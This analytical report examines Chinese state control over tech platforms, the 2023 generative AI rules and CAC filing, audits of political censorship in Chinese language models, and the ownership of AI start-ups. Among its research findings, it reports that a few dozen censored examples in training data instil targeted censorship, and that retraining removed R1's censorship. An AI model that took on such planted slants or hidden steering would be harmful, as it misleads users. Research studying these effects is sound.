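The hierarchy runs from the top leaders down through the agencies and firms to the public. The leaders are generalists and leave most decisions to the agencies, whose officials depend on their superiors for promotion. In the 2010s the leaders wanted internet companies to grow, and in 2015 they adopted Internet Plus, a programme that Tencent's Pony Ma had first proposed. An official who acted against a platform risked displeasing the leadership, so agencies did little and reported little bad news to their superiors. When JD.com complained in 2015 about Alibaba's treatment of merchants, the antitrust authority took five years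 to open a case.

Ma's speech changed the officials' incentives. The financial regulators reported the dispute to the top leaders, who stopped the listing, and in December 2020 the Politburo made it a priority to prevent the excessive expansion of capital. Each agency could now prove its loyalty and win new powers by being strict. Companies in China seldom sue the government, and courts rarely overrule it, so little restrained the agencies. Policy therefore swung from very lax to very harsh, a pattern Zhang calls volatility.

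Fragility refers to the results. Investors who cannot predict the next measure sell their shares or stay away. News of the damage reaches the leaders slowly, and when they react, they reverse course abruptly. Afterwards, even a minor rule can cause a panic. Zhang told The Wire China that officials had not expected the market to react so violently to draft video game rules in December 2023, although earlier drafts had circulated among lawyers.

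### Was the campaign planned?

Zhang argues that regulators had real problems to deal with in each case, so it is too simple to say, as many do, that Xi planned the campaign, or at least ordered it, to bring private business under the party's control. The central bank, for example, had watched private financial groups collapse and feared having to rescue Ant. It had been tightening the rules since 2018 and issued more draft rules in the summer of 2020, months before Ma's speech.

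Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden, argues more carefully that the crackdown was planned. In The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic*, he points out that work on the personal information law began in 2018. In 2019 the State Council published a list of abuses by platforms and assigned ministries to deal with them. He calls the campaign a "rectification", meaning a lasting change in how the state governs the sector. *The Great Rectification* (Creemers 2023) identifies six policy goals behind it.

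Creemers argues persuasively that officials were already working on most of the campaign's rules before Ma's speech. But a plan made in 2019 does not explain why the antitrust authority waited until the month after Ant's listing was halted to investigate Alibaba, or why several agencies then acted at once. Rivalry between agencies explains their behavior better than a master plan does. Creemers himself found no clear evidence of much coordination between them, and some acted outside their usual remit. The central bank drafted competition rules for online payments, although it has no power to enforce the antitrust law. The CAC punished Didi mainly for privacy violations, although by one lawyer's reading the privacy law leaves enforcement to other departments.

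Zhang's model does not predict when the leaders will change their minds, so almost any sequence of lenient and harsh years would fit it.

The model's account of divisions within the state is its most useful part for understanding control. Under fragmented authoritarianism, these divisions help firms find allies. Ant was well placed to do so because its investors included Boyu Capital, a private equity firm co-founded by a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin, but no ally saved its listing. Once the leaders had made their wishes plain, rivalry among the agencies added to the pressure on the companies.

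### The cost to start-ups

The campaign also affected companies that regulators never investigated. In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues tested whether restraining the big platforms made room for new firms. They used data from 2020 to 2022 to compare 168 technology-related industries before and after China's antitrust guidelines for platforms took effect on 7 February 2021. The big platforms had been very active in 41 of these industries before the guidelines, and the other 127 served as a comparison. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed, so a slump that affected both equally cancels out.

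Relative to the comparison group, the number of investments per month in the exposed industries fell by 22.66%, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%. Early-stage funding accounted for most of the fall in investments. Founders also changed their plans, and new companies in these industries were less likely to resemble the large platforms.

These estimates could be too low or too high. Ant's listing had failed three months before the guidelines took effect, so some investors had probably already pulled back, which would make the measured fall too small. If investors moved money from the exposed industries to the others, the comparison would exaggerate the loss to the country. There is some sign that they did, since Creemers notes that venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, and Zhang saw investors turn from consumer internet firms to more strategic technologies.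 AI start-ups may even have gained. The data end in 2022, so they cannot show how long the effect lasted.

Evidence on the large companies is thinner. New hiring at leading internet firms was down 50% year on year in December 2021, according to figures cited in the DigiChina forum. The founders of ByteDance and the online retailer Pinduoduo stepped down from their top posts in 2021, but each cited personal reasons, and nobody has shown that the crackdown caused either departure.

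### The reversal

Zhang dates the first clear signs of easing to early 2022. In January 2023 a senior banking regulator said the clean-up of the platforms' financial businesses was "basically complete", and Didi began accepting new users again. In July 2023, five days after regulators announced Ant's fine, the state planning agency praised Alibaba and Tencent for contributing to innovation. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada links the easing to weak consumer spending, rising youth unemployment and tension with the United States. American export controls mattered too, because Beijing now wanted its richest technology companies to help develop chips and AI.

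On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing and told them that the party's basic policy towards private business would not change. Jack Ma, Pony Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng attended. On 30 April the legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, China's first law devoted to private business, which took effect on 20 May. It promises private firms equal access to markets and forbids officials to impose fines or fees without a legal basis. It also requires private firms to support the party's leadership.

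The new law would probably not have prevented the crackdown. Alibaba's fine, at 4% of sales, was well below the antitrust law's maximum of 10%, and the CAC cited three statutes against Didi. The new law mainly restrains local officials who pressure companies for money, and it gives firms no independent court in which to challenge a decision by the leadership.

The state kept the powers it had gained. The data laws and the capital rules for lenders remain, and regulators have found new uses for their authority. According to Caixin Global (2026), in October 2025 they began testing a list of 49 prohibited platform practices in the hotel and restaurant industries. The list is meant to curb destructive price wars.

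### Punishing firms and needing them

The reversal shows a limit to coercion. In 2021 officials mostly wanted companies to stop doing things, such as listing abroad or tying merchants to one site, and threats work well for that. By 2025 they wanted companies to spend heavily on an uncertain technology. Threats work less well for that, because a frightened company can obey every order and still invest less. Tencent told investors in August 2022 that it had left secondary businesses and cut marketing and operating costs (Fortune, 2022). Zhang at first expected the crackdown to push the platforms towards advanced technology, but by 2024 she thought it had probably widened the gap with American companies, because it had left the Chinese ones smaller and their investors wary.

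Alibaba's AI and cloud spending plan of February 2025 was about 21 times its antitrust fine. Another campaign like the one in 2021 would put far more investment at risk than the state could collect in penalties, which gives the largest developers some protection. In 2024 Zhang predicted on similar grounds that regulators were highly unlikely to act aggressively against big AI firms. But the protection lasts only as long as the leaders value AI investment more than their other aims for the company. It is also weaker where they see a threat to national security, as they did with Didi.

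The companies also remember 2021. When the CAC announced Didi's fine, a CAC official said each case should serve as a warning to others. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, the same year Moonshot was founded, so the founders of both companies had already watched the crackdown.

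## The 2023 rules for generative AI and the control of political content

The campaign against the platforms was ending when ChatGPT prompted Chinese companies to race to build their own chatbots. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) that companies would have struggled to obey. The final rules of 10 July removed or softened most of the demands that were hard to meet, but kept the control of political content almost intact. The rules give us two conflict cases. Companies wanted lighter duties than the draft imposed, and they had a commercial reason to resist the political controls, because a chatbot that refuses questions is a worse product.

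### From the April draft to the July rules

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. AGORA, a database of AI policy, includes an English version of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The main clauses compare as follows.

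| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public in mainland China | Services to the public only, with an explicit exemption for companies, universities and institutes that do not offer one |
| Truth of answers | Output must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Quality of training data | Providers guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve it |
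| Source of training data | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Official check before launch | Security assessment and filing for every public service | The same, but only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people |
| Users' identity | Providers check real names | No clause |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline |
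| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | None of its own, but other laws' penalties apply |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values", with a list of banned content | The same, with a slightly shorter list |
| Responsibility for output | The provider's | The provider's |

The demand for truth was the hardest to meet. A language model produces text that is likely given its training, without checking facts, so no developer could promise that every answer would be correct. Nor could a developer vouch for training data that runs to trillions of words. The policy researcher Matt Sheehan thought at the time that chatbots might never be able to meet this demand. Under the July rules, developers must instead make an effort, which they can show by describing what they did.

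The change in scope was smaller than it looks. Inside Privacy's *China proposes draft measures to regulate generative AI* (2023) noted that the draft already covered services "provided to the public in mainland China". But the draft also named research and development, which left it unclear whether a laboratory testing a model in private had to comply. The July text made clear that a developer could train and test any model, and sell it abroad, before it had to deal with the CAC's assessors.

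The draft required every public service to have a security assessment before launch, which came close to a licence, although neither the draft nor the July rules created an AI licence by name. The July rules limited the requirement to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". On paper this exempted many products, but the filing system shows that it exempted very few in practice.

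The final rules kept substantial duties from the draft. Mok (2023), in *Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comments)*, identified the provider's liability for the lawful origin of its training data as central to the draft, and the final rules kept a version of it. They also kept the provider's responsibility for whatever its model produces, as though the company had written the text itself. The only real cut to the political restrictions was to a vague ban on content that might disturb the economic or social order. The final rules still banned content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image.

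### Who pressed for the changes

Some of the pressure is on record. The CAC took public comments until 10 May, and the law firm Han Kun (2023) published a commentary on the practical difficulties the draft would cause and suggested ways to deal with them. Chinese legal scholars also criticised the draft openly. Han Kun's commentary is a fair guide to what its clients disliked, but it does not show that the CAC acted on their complaints. The CAC did not publish the comments it received or say what it did with them.

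In Sheehan's account of how earlier AI rules were made, such open argument is a normal stage. Scholars, think tanks and companies debate a problem, and their ideas reach the officials who draft the text and bargain over it with other ministries. It is therefore plausible that outsiders shaped the July rules, though his account does not show which outsiders did.

The best evidence of the economic ministries' role is the list of signatories. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other regulators joined it in issuing the final rules in July, among them the NDRC and the ministries of education, science and industry, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The final text also has longer passages on helping the industry, for instance by sharing computing power and public training data, which are the kinds of measures those ministries care about. The signatures and the wording suggest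 that the ministries took the companies' side and forced the CAC to retreat, though no published minute or memoir confirms this.

Alternatively, the CAC may have been following its superiors, who had noticed that China was behind, rather than losing an argument with companies and ministries. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence and to build a good environment for innovation, while guarding against risks. The cycle described by the Carnegie Endowment, in which leaders loosen control when they feel weak, would also lead to this result.

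This episode lends some support to the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, since a demand that firms disliked changed in their favour while other ministries were joining the process. The support is modest because firms, economic ministries and probably the Politburo all wanted the same thing by May 2023, and only the CAC had put its name to the stricter version.

### How a developer files a model

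A company first has to decide whether it must file, which depends on whether its service has "public opinion properties", a term the rules do not define. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found that in practice the term covers all AI services open to the Chinese public, including chatbots, image generators and the interfaces programmers use to access a model. Officials have therefore reversed most of the concession made on this point in the July text.

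The first of the two tracks covers algorithms as they work in a particular product, and companies complete it entirely online. They upload a business licence, proof that a named employee is responsible for the algorithm, a letter of commitment and a security self-assessment on a CAC template. The CAC has seven templates for different kinds of algorithm, two of them for generative AI. Companies must also describe the product, report its monthly users and explain how they protect children.

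The second track, for large models, is much more demanding. The developer also submits its service agreement, the rules its staff used to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It then deals in person with the local CAC office, which tests the model and sends it back for changes, sometimes repeatedly. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for these in-person reviews. They resemble administrative guidance more than a published procedure, and a developer has nowhere obvious to appeal if an official keeps asking for more.

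Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence*, a study funded by Sweden's psychological defence agency, that the keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries. The CAC keeps its test questions secret, but TC260, a technical committee under its authority, has published a standard with 31 criteria for a model's output and sample questions for them. The samples include questions about how to use social media to promote democratization in Taiwan and how controversial works of art reach the public. Biological weapons come up once, in a question about accusing a country, without evidence, of developing them.

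An earlier version of the standard, from February 2024, sets the pass marks. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs two other banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first, and no more than 5% of those sampled from the second, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A chatbot that refused every political question would therefore fail. Officials want chatbots to answer many of these questions in an acceptable way.

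If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number and lists the service in one of the Word documents it periodically publishes. Some app stores will not list a new AI app without a number. The developer must report later changes within ten working days. A company that skips the process risks an order to take the service down, a fine and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible.

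Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organizations on the register as of November 2025. About 67% were generative AI services and another 20% were generative tools for business customers. Tencent had 33 entries, ByteDance 23 and Baidu 19, while 76% of the organizations had only one. DeepSeek had two, the first registered in June 2024, seven months before R1 made the company famous. Far fewer services complete the stricter track. The CAC reported that 238 generative AI services did so in 2024, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

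Approval is common, but these figures do not show how hard it is to get. The CAC lists only the services that pass, not those that fail, withdraw or are still waiting, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. The clearest delay to a large developer came at the start. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, more than five months later and two weeks after the rules took effect. Several other companies opened theirs on the same day, which suggests they had been waiting for permission. Filing can also benefit companies financially, as Shenzhen offers them up to a million yuan for each algorithm they register.

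The checks continue after launch. After its 2024 audits, the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI between April and July 2025. According to the CAC's own account, which Pan and Xu quote, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable sources of data, and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic material. The CAC has reason to make its campaign sound successful, but its account shows that officials targeted the data developers feed into their models as well as the answers chatbots give.

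### Labels and the general AI law

Since 1 September 2025, separate rules have required companies to label AI-generated content with a visible or audible mark for users and a hidden mark in the file's metadata for other software to detect. Platforms must look for the hidden mark and warn users about content that seems to lack one. The large platforms introduced labels as the rules took effect. Labelling requires some engineering work and may irritate a few users, so their compliance is little evidence of how they would respond to a much more burdensome demand.

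A general AI law has made much less progress. In its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council promised to send a draft to the national legislature. In its 2025 plan, it replaced that promise with a vaguer reference to legislation for the healthy development of AI. The legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding a short article on AI that took effect in January 2026. In mid-2026, filing was still based on rules that the CAC and other ministries had issued, as Pi and colleagues describe, and not on a general statute.

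The delay benefits developers because a comprehensive law could bring new duties. But it also leaves them exposed, because ministries can change their own rules faster than the legislature can change a law, and the CAC decides what terms such as "public opinion properties" mean.

### What audits of the models found

Researchers can test compliance with the content rules by asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, drawing on subjects that Chinese censors had blocked elsewhere and on human rights reports. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel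 Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

The difference between Chinese and American models could come from training data, since decades of censorship have removed much of this material from the Chinese internet. To check, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. The Chinese models refused somewhat less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the four Chinese models, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it came from a university laboratory.

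For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models (ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the English requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about invented towns. A general tendency to refuse political requests cannot explain that difference. American models also refused more of the requests about China (23%) than of those about the foreign democracy (none), so the Chinese rules are probably not the only cause.

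Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism and concentrate on posts that could bring people together. In the same experiment, the models were also stricter about mobilization, refusing 54% of requests to mobilize people in support of the government and 24% of requests merely to express support. But they also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organizing anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of them as involving no mobilization, so the refusals did not come from an inability to tell criticism from mobilization.

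Developers may therefore block more than the state's own censors would. A company has reason to do this if it faces punishment when its chatbot helps a critic but only risks annoying a customer when the chatbot refuses. If caution is the cause, the state is controlling developers through their anticipation of punishment. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that safety training on other subjects also affected how the models handle politics, or that the models learned the behavior from their training data.

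Counting refusals can miss much of this control. The models that Liu and colleagues tested evaded the request without declining it in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones, for example by sending the user to official channels. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, put 16 pointed questions in Chinese to three generations of Alibaba's small Qwen models. The April 2025 version refused a quarter of them. The February 2026 versions refused none, but an automated judge gave their answers the highest possible score for repeating the party's position. Sixteen questions and one judge are thin evidence, but *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports something similar for models that interpret images. Zhipu's newest model refused only 0.1% of prompts in that study, less than any of the foreign models.

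The pass marks would encourage a shift from refusals to approved answers, since a model can fail by refusing too many questions as well as too few. The shift also suits the companies, because users prefer answers to refusals.

The rules have little effect outside politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested DeepSeek on a wide range of social topics and recorded refusal rates of 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, which fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put questions about company reports to eight Chinese models, which refused in 18 of 23,736 attempts. Three DeepSeek models declined the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi.

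Not every refusal reflects Chinese policy. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that Qwen and DeepSeek, when asked about political figures in several languages, refused most often in Arabic. Some of those refusals occurred because the model did not recognize the person.

The audits also found wide differences among companies that file with the same regulator. Frank compared 32 questions on subjects sensitive in China with 32 matched questions about other countries. Baidu's model censored the Chinese subjects 74 percentage points more often than the foreign ones, Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored them 9 points more often, and MiniMax's model showed no difference, while a Zhipu model censored them slightly less often. An earlier round with only eight questions had given very different results for several of the models, so the small gaps mean little, but Baidu's is too large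 to be noise. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that Chinese models divide into those aimed at users at home and those aimed at users abroad. The state evidently sets a minimum for services in China and leaves developers some choice about how, and how far, to go beyond it.

### Hosted apps and downloadable weights

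Much of that choice is whether to train the censorship into the model's weights, the parameters that users download, or to add a separate filter to the developer's own app. The CAC supervises services to the public in China, but it cannot see what a downloaded model does on a computer in Berlin. If developers obeyed only where officials look, we would expect censorship in their apps but not in the weights.

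The apps censor more. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers monitor the conversation and can interrupt or overwrite an answer about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen protests, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). When *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, Alibaba's hosted Qwen3 Max returned error messages to sensitive questions, apparently because a filter blocked them before they reached the model.

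But censorship is also built into the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 censored and three American models answered. R1 censored them even when people ran it on their own machines. In 97% of these cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing, and left out the step-by-step reasoning it normally shows first. R1 still censored almost all the questions when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found a subtler form of censorship, in which R1's reasoning mentioned sensitive terms that its final answer left out.

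Naseh and colleagues then tried the same questions on other DeepSeek models. V3, the general model from which DeepSeek built R1, censored about 13% of them. Six smaller models, which DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, censored 0.3% or less. The researchers had chosen the questions because R1 failed on them, so R1 was bound to look worst. Even so, models that DeepSeek published within weeks of each other treated the same subjects very differently.

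The censorship in R1's published weights is what we would expect from a company that did the required work once and did not bother to undo it, so it does not show loyalty. Nobody required DeepSeek to censor foreigners who run the model themselves. But DeepSeek also used R1 in its Chinese app, and filing covers a model's training data and answers as well as the filters around it. A developer that trains one model to pass the filing process in China and then publishes it will export the censorship without meaning to. Making an uncensored version for foreigners would bring DeepSeek little money and some political risk.

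The small models are more informative because the app did not run on them. DeepSeek seems to have made no effort to carry R1's stock answers over to them, which suggests that it complied roughly only where it was checked. But when Frank had people review one of these small models' answers to 32 sensitive questions in Chinese, they judged 78% to be propaganda. DeepSeek may have inherited this slant rather than chosen it, since the model was built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and another Qwen model scored 94%. A small Zhipu model, GLM-4, answered 88% of the same questions accurately and produced no propaganda. Zhipu has state investors and files with the CAC like everyone else, yet it published weights that discuss Tiananmen more or less factually in Chinese.

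Removing the censorship is not difficult either. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts and released a version that answered all 10,030 questions without the stock replies. Colville and colleagues warn that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek can still present China's official view on less notorious subjects, because people who remove censorship usually test for little besides Tiananmen. They found some steering toward official views in models from all ten companies they examined.

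### How firmly the state holds on content

The state gave up less on political content than on any other part of the 2023 rules. Between April and July it dropped its requirement that output be true, its deadline for retraining, the rules' own fines and the check on users' names. A chatbot may now be wrong about chemistry without breaking the rules if the company has tried to make it accurate, but it may not question the party's rule. Political content is also the first priority at every later step in the system, from the keyword list to the audits.

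Even for political content, officials set pass marks that allow a few bad answers in every hundred, and they have let developers publish weights that foreigners can retrain as they please. That tolerance suggests that the leadership cares mainly about what people in China read. Enforcing anything stricter abroad would also be very hard without ending the release of weights altogether.

The companies' obedience is nearly complete where the CAC tests it, but party-state capitalism and fragmented authoritarianism both predict obedience on Taiwan and Tiananmen, so this evidence hardly helps us choose between the two theories. Obeying is also easy. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, the resulting model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan and did about as well as before on mathematics and science. A developer can meet the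 state's firmest demand with a few dozen examples and a filter, which is easier than replacing its chips.

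## Who owns and who votes in DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other start-ups

A shareholder with enough votes can replace a company's managers, which a regulator cannot do by withholding a filing number. Cheng and Lim found that the state mostly holds non-controlling stakes in AI companies, but their sample did not include DeepSeek or Moonshot. State investors have since put about 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) into DeepSeek alone and received hardly any votes in return.

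### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan (over $7 billion) in its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026. According to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion yuan himself, although some observers had expected the state's semiconductor fund to lead the round. Tencent put in 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates 5 billion. The national AI fund contributed about 980 million, or 2% of the total.

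The commercial investors bought into DeepSeek through a limited partnership, in which they supply capital and share the profits while a general partner makes the decisions. Liang holds 99% of the company that serves as general partner, so he controls the votes attached to the partnership's shares. The investors also agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner. In return they got priority access to financial information and to later funding rounds, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026).

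Only the national AI fund bought its shares directly and kept its voting rights. According to a July company filing described in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), the fund held 0.28% of DeepSeek and the partnership held 8.52%.

In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied about 27% of it, according to figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks, CICC and Citic Securities, each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan. Tencent and CATL put in 10 billion yuan each, so the $15 billion ChinaTechNews attributed to them was evidently the size of the whole round.

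DeepSeek had planned to raise 50 billion yuan but doubled the target partway through. Liang's earlier remark that money had never been the problem no longer held. One reason for the increase was the price of computing. The price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of fundraising. The company also wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended. In the first seven months of 2026, it spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure and had revenue of 475 million, according to figures cited in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026).

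### Whether the new state money votes

The October investors put their money into a second partnership and again received no votes (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). This partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Liang's company contributed 0.0001% of the partnership's capital but is its general partner.

*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists all 31 new partners in the partnership's filing, with their percentages. China Mobile and Citic Securities hold 7.65% each, a vehicle linked to China Life 4.78%, China Telecom 2.87%, two CICC vehicles 1.91% together, and a fund linked to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC 1.60%. These stakes add up to about 26.5% of the partnership, or roughly 28 billion yuan, so nearly all the money that state investors reportedly supplied went through it.

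The remainder probably came from the national AI fund, which added another 1 billion yuan in October. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, but the partnership took only 3,438,974 yuan of the increase, according to figures in 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) and IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The remaining 32,237 yuan is 0.16% of the company, worth about 1 billion yuan at the October valuation. So the fund probably bought shares directly again and now holds about 0.4% of the company, with voting rights. DeepSeek has not disclosed the details.

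On these figures, state investors own about 5% of DeepSeek and cast about 0.4% of the votes. Liang's own holding has fallen to 67.42%, but if he votes the shares of both partnerships, he controls about 92% of the votes, more than enough to change the company's charter on his own. The 5% may be a little low because private funds can also contain state money. Monolith, a venture firm that invested in October, raised part of its 7.5 billion yuan from 13 listed companies, including Zijin Mining, whose largest shareholder belongs to a local government.

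### Following the money behind Moonshot

Look-through ownership is meant to find such money. It is a shareholding calculated by following each fund and partnership back to its final owners and multiplying the percentages at each step. If a city supplied half the capital of a fund that held 4% of a company, the city's look-through share would be 2%. WireScreen used this method on five start-ups in August 2026. The firm sells ownership data, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise state holdings that a quick search would miss.

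Moonshot's Beijing business has 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. The founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8%, a growth fund 11.8%, a technology fund 4%, and Tencent and nine others the rest. WireScreen traced the owners of these shareholders and found 18 government bodies with a combined indirect stake of 18.1%. The national pension reserve fund has 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7%, and the central agency for state-owned companies 1.3%. The smallest holder, a district office, has 0.1%. WireScreen counted state enterprises (4.5%) and guidance funds (3.6%) separately, and left out state-linked insurers, which hold another 1.8%.

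The 18.1% is a share of any profits, and it is weak evidence of who makes decisions. A city that invests in a fund is usually a limited partner, like DeepSeek's investors, and the fund's manager votes the shares. The 18 bodies also answer to different superiors, and nothing suggests that Yangzhou's government, with 1%, consults the pension fund about Moonshot's models. Even if all 18 acted together, they would hold far fewer shares in the Beijing company than Yang does.

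The Beijing company may also be only part of the Moonshot group. Many Chinese start-ups have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, where foreign venture funds and often the founders hold their shares. The parent's shareholder list is generally private unless the company goes public. Estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%, and Moonshot has never confirmed one. A large stake held through an offshore parent would not appear on the Beijing register, so Yang's 51.8% and the state's 18.1% may not be their shares of the whole group. A Chinese register can be misleading, as it was for StepFun. WireScreen lists a 99% controlling holding in StepFun's Chinese company before a restructuring in April 2026, although Tencent and several venture funds had invested in the group.

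The method can also lead to the wrong owner. WireScreen attributes 1.7% of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0% to Xu Chenye, both Tencent founders, and describes these as personal interests. But Tencent supplied a third of the money in the first partnership, which held 8.52% of DeepSeek. Tencent's share was therefore about 2.8%, almost the same as the two founders' combined 2.7%. Founders of Chinese internet companies are often the registered owners of mainland businesses that their listed parent controls by contract. WireScreen probably traced Tencent's investment to its registered owners rather than finding a separate personal investment.

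The table combines WireScreen's figures with the later filings for DeepSeek.

| Company | Founders' position | State holdings | Structure and listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang owns 67.4% and controls about 92% of votes | About 5%, nearly all without votes | Private; preparing to list in Shanghai |
| Moonshot | Yang owns 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1% of the Beijing company, through funds | Private; offshore parent |
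| StepFun | 99% of the Chinese company before April 2026; later figure unknown | Shanghai state funds and China Life invested in January 2026; shares unknown | Private; gave up its offshore structure |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie had 72.1% of votes at listing, and 22.7% of shares by July 2026 | No figure given | Listed in Hong Kong; offshore parent |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together control 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Listed in Hong Kong; Chinese parent |

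These figures vary in reliability. WireScreen took Zhipu's from its listing prospectus, for which the company is legally responsible. DeepSeek's 0.28% state stake matches the July filing. WireScreen's August figure for Liang, 81.6%, becomes 67.4% when adjusted for dilution from the October share issue, which matches what IT之家 reported in November. But Moonshot's 18.1% does not appear in any published document. Moonshot has filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), and a public prospectus would allow the first proper check of that figure.

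The largest outside investors are often other AI developers. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three. Alibaba's 12.6% of MiniMax is the largest outside stake in that company. Officials have regulated Tencent for two decades, and some may find it easier to influence a start-up through Tencent than through a 1% holding in a fund, though no reported case shows them doing so.

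### Bringing the parent companies home

Regulators have put more pressure on the offshore parents than on the founders' voting rights. Having a foreign-registered parent, a structure investors call a "red chip", made it easier for Chinese technology companies to take foreign venture capital and list abroad. Li (2026) reported in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* that by mid-2026, closer official scrutiny of foreign capital was forcing more companies to dismantle the structure.

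StepFun gave up its offshore structure in April 2026 and turned its Chinese business into a joint-stock company, the form a Chinese company needs to list. 01.AI has also restructured its offshore holdings and hopes to list in Hong Kong in 2027, according to *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot* (Chang, 2026). Moonshot was reportedly considering the same step in August.

This is a conflict case because the companies had chosen the offshore structure and had no evident commercial reason to abandon it just before listing. At least two developers dismantled it, even though doing so means moving or buying out every foreign investor's shares and can bring a large tax bill. The parent company is then subject to Chinese company law, and officials can more easily see and block changes in its ownership. The Manus case involves the limits on American investors in particular.

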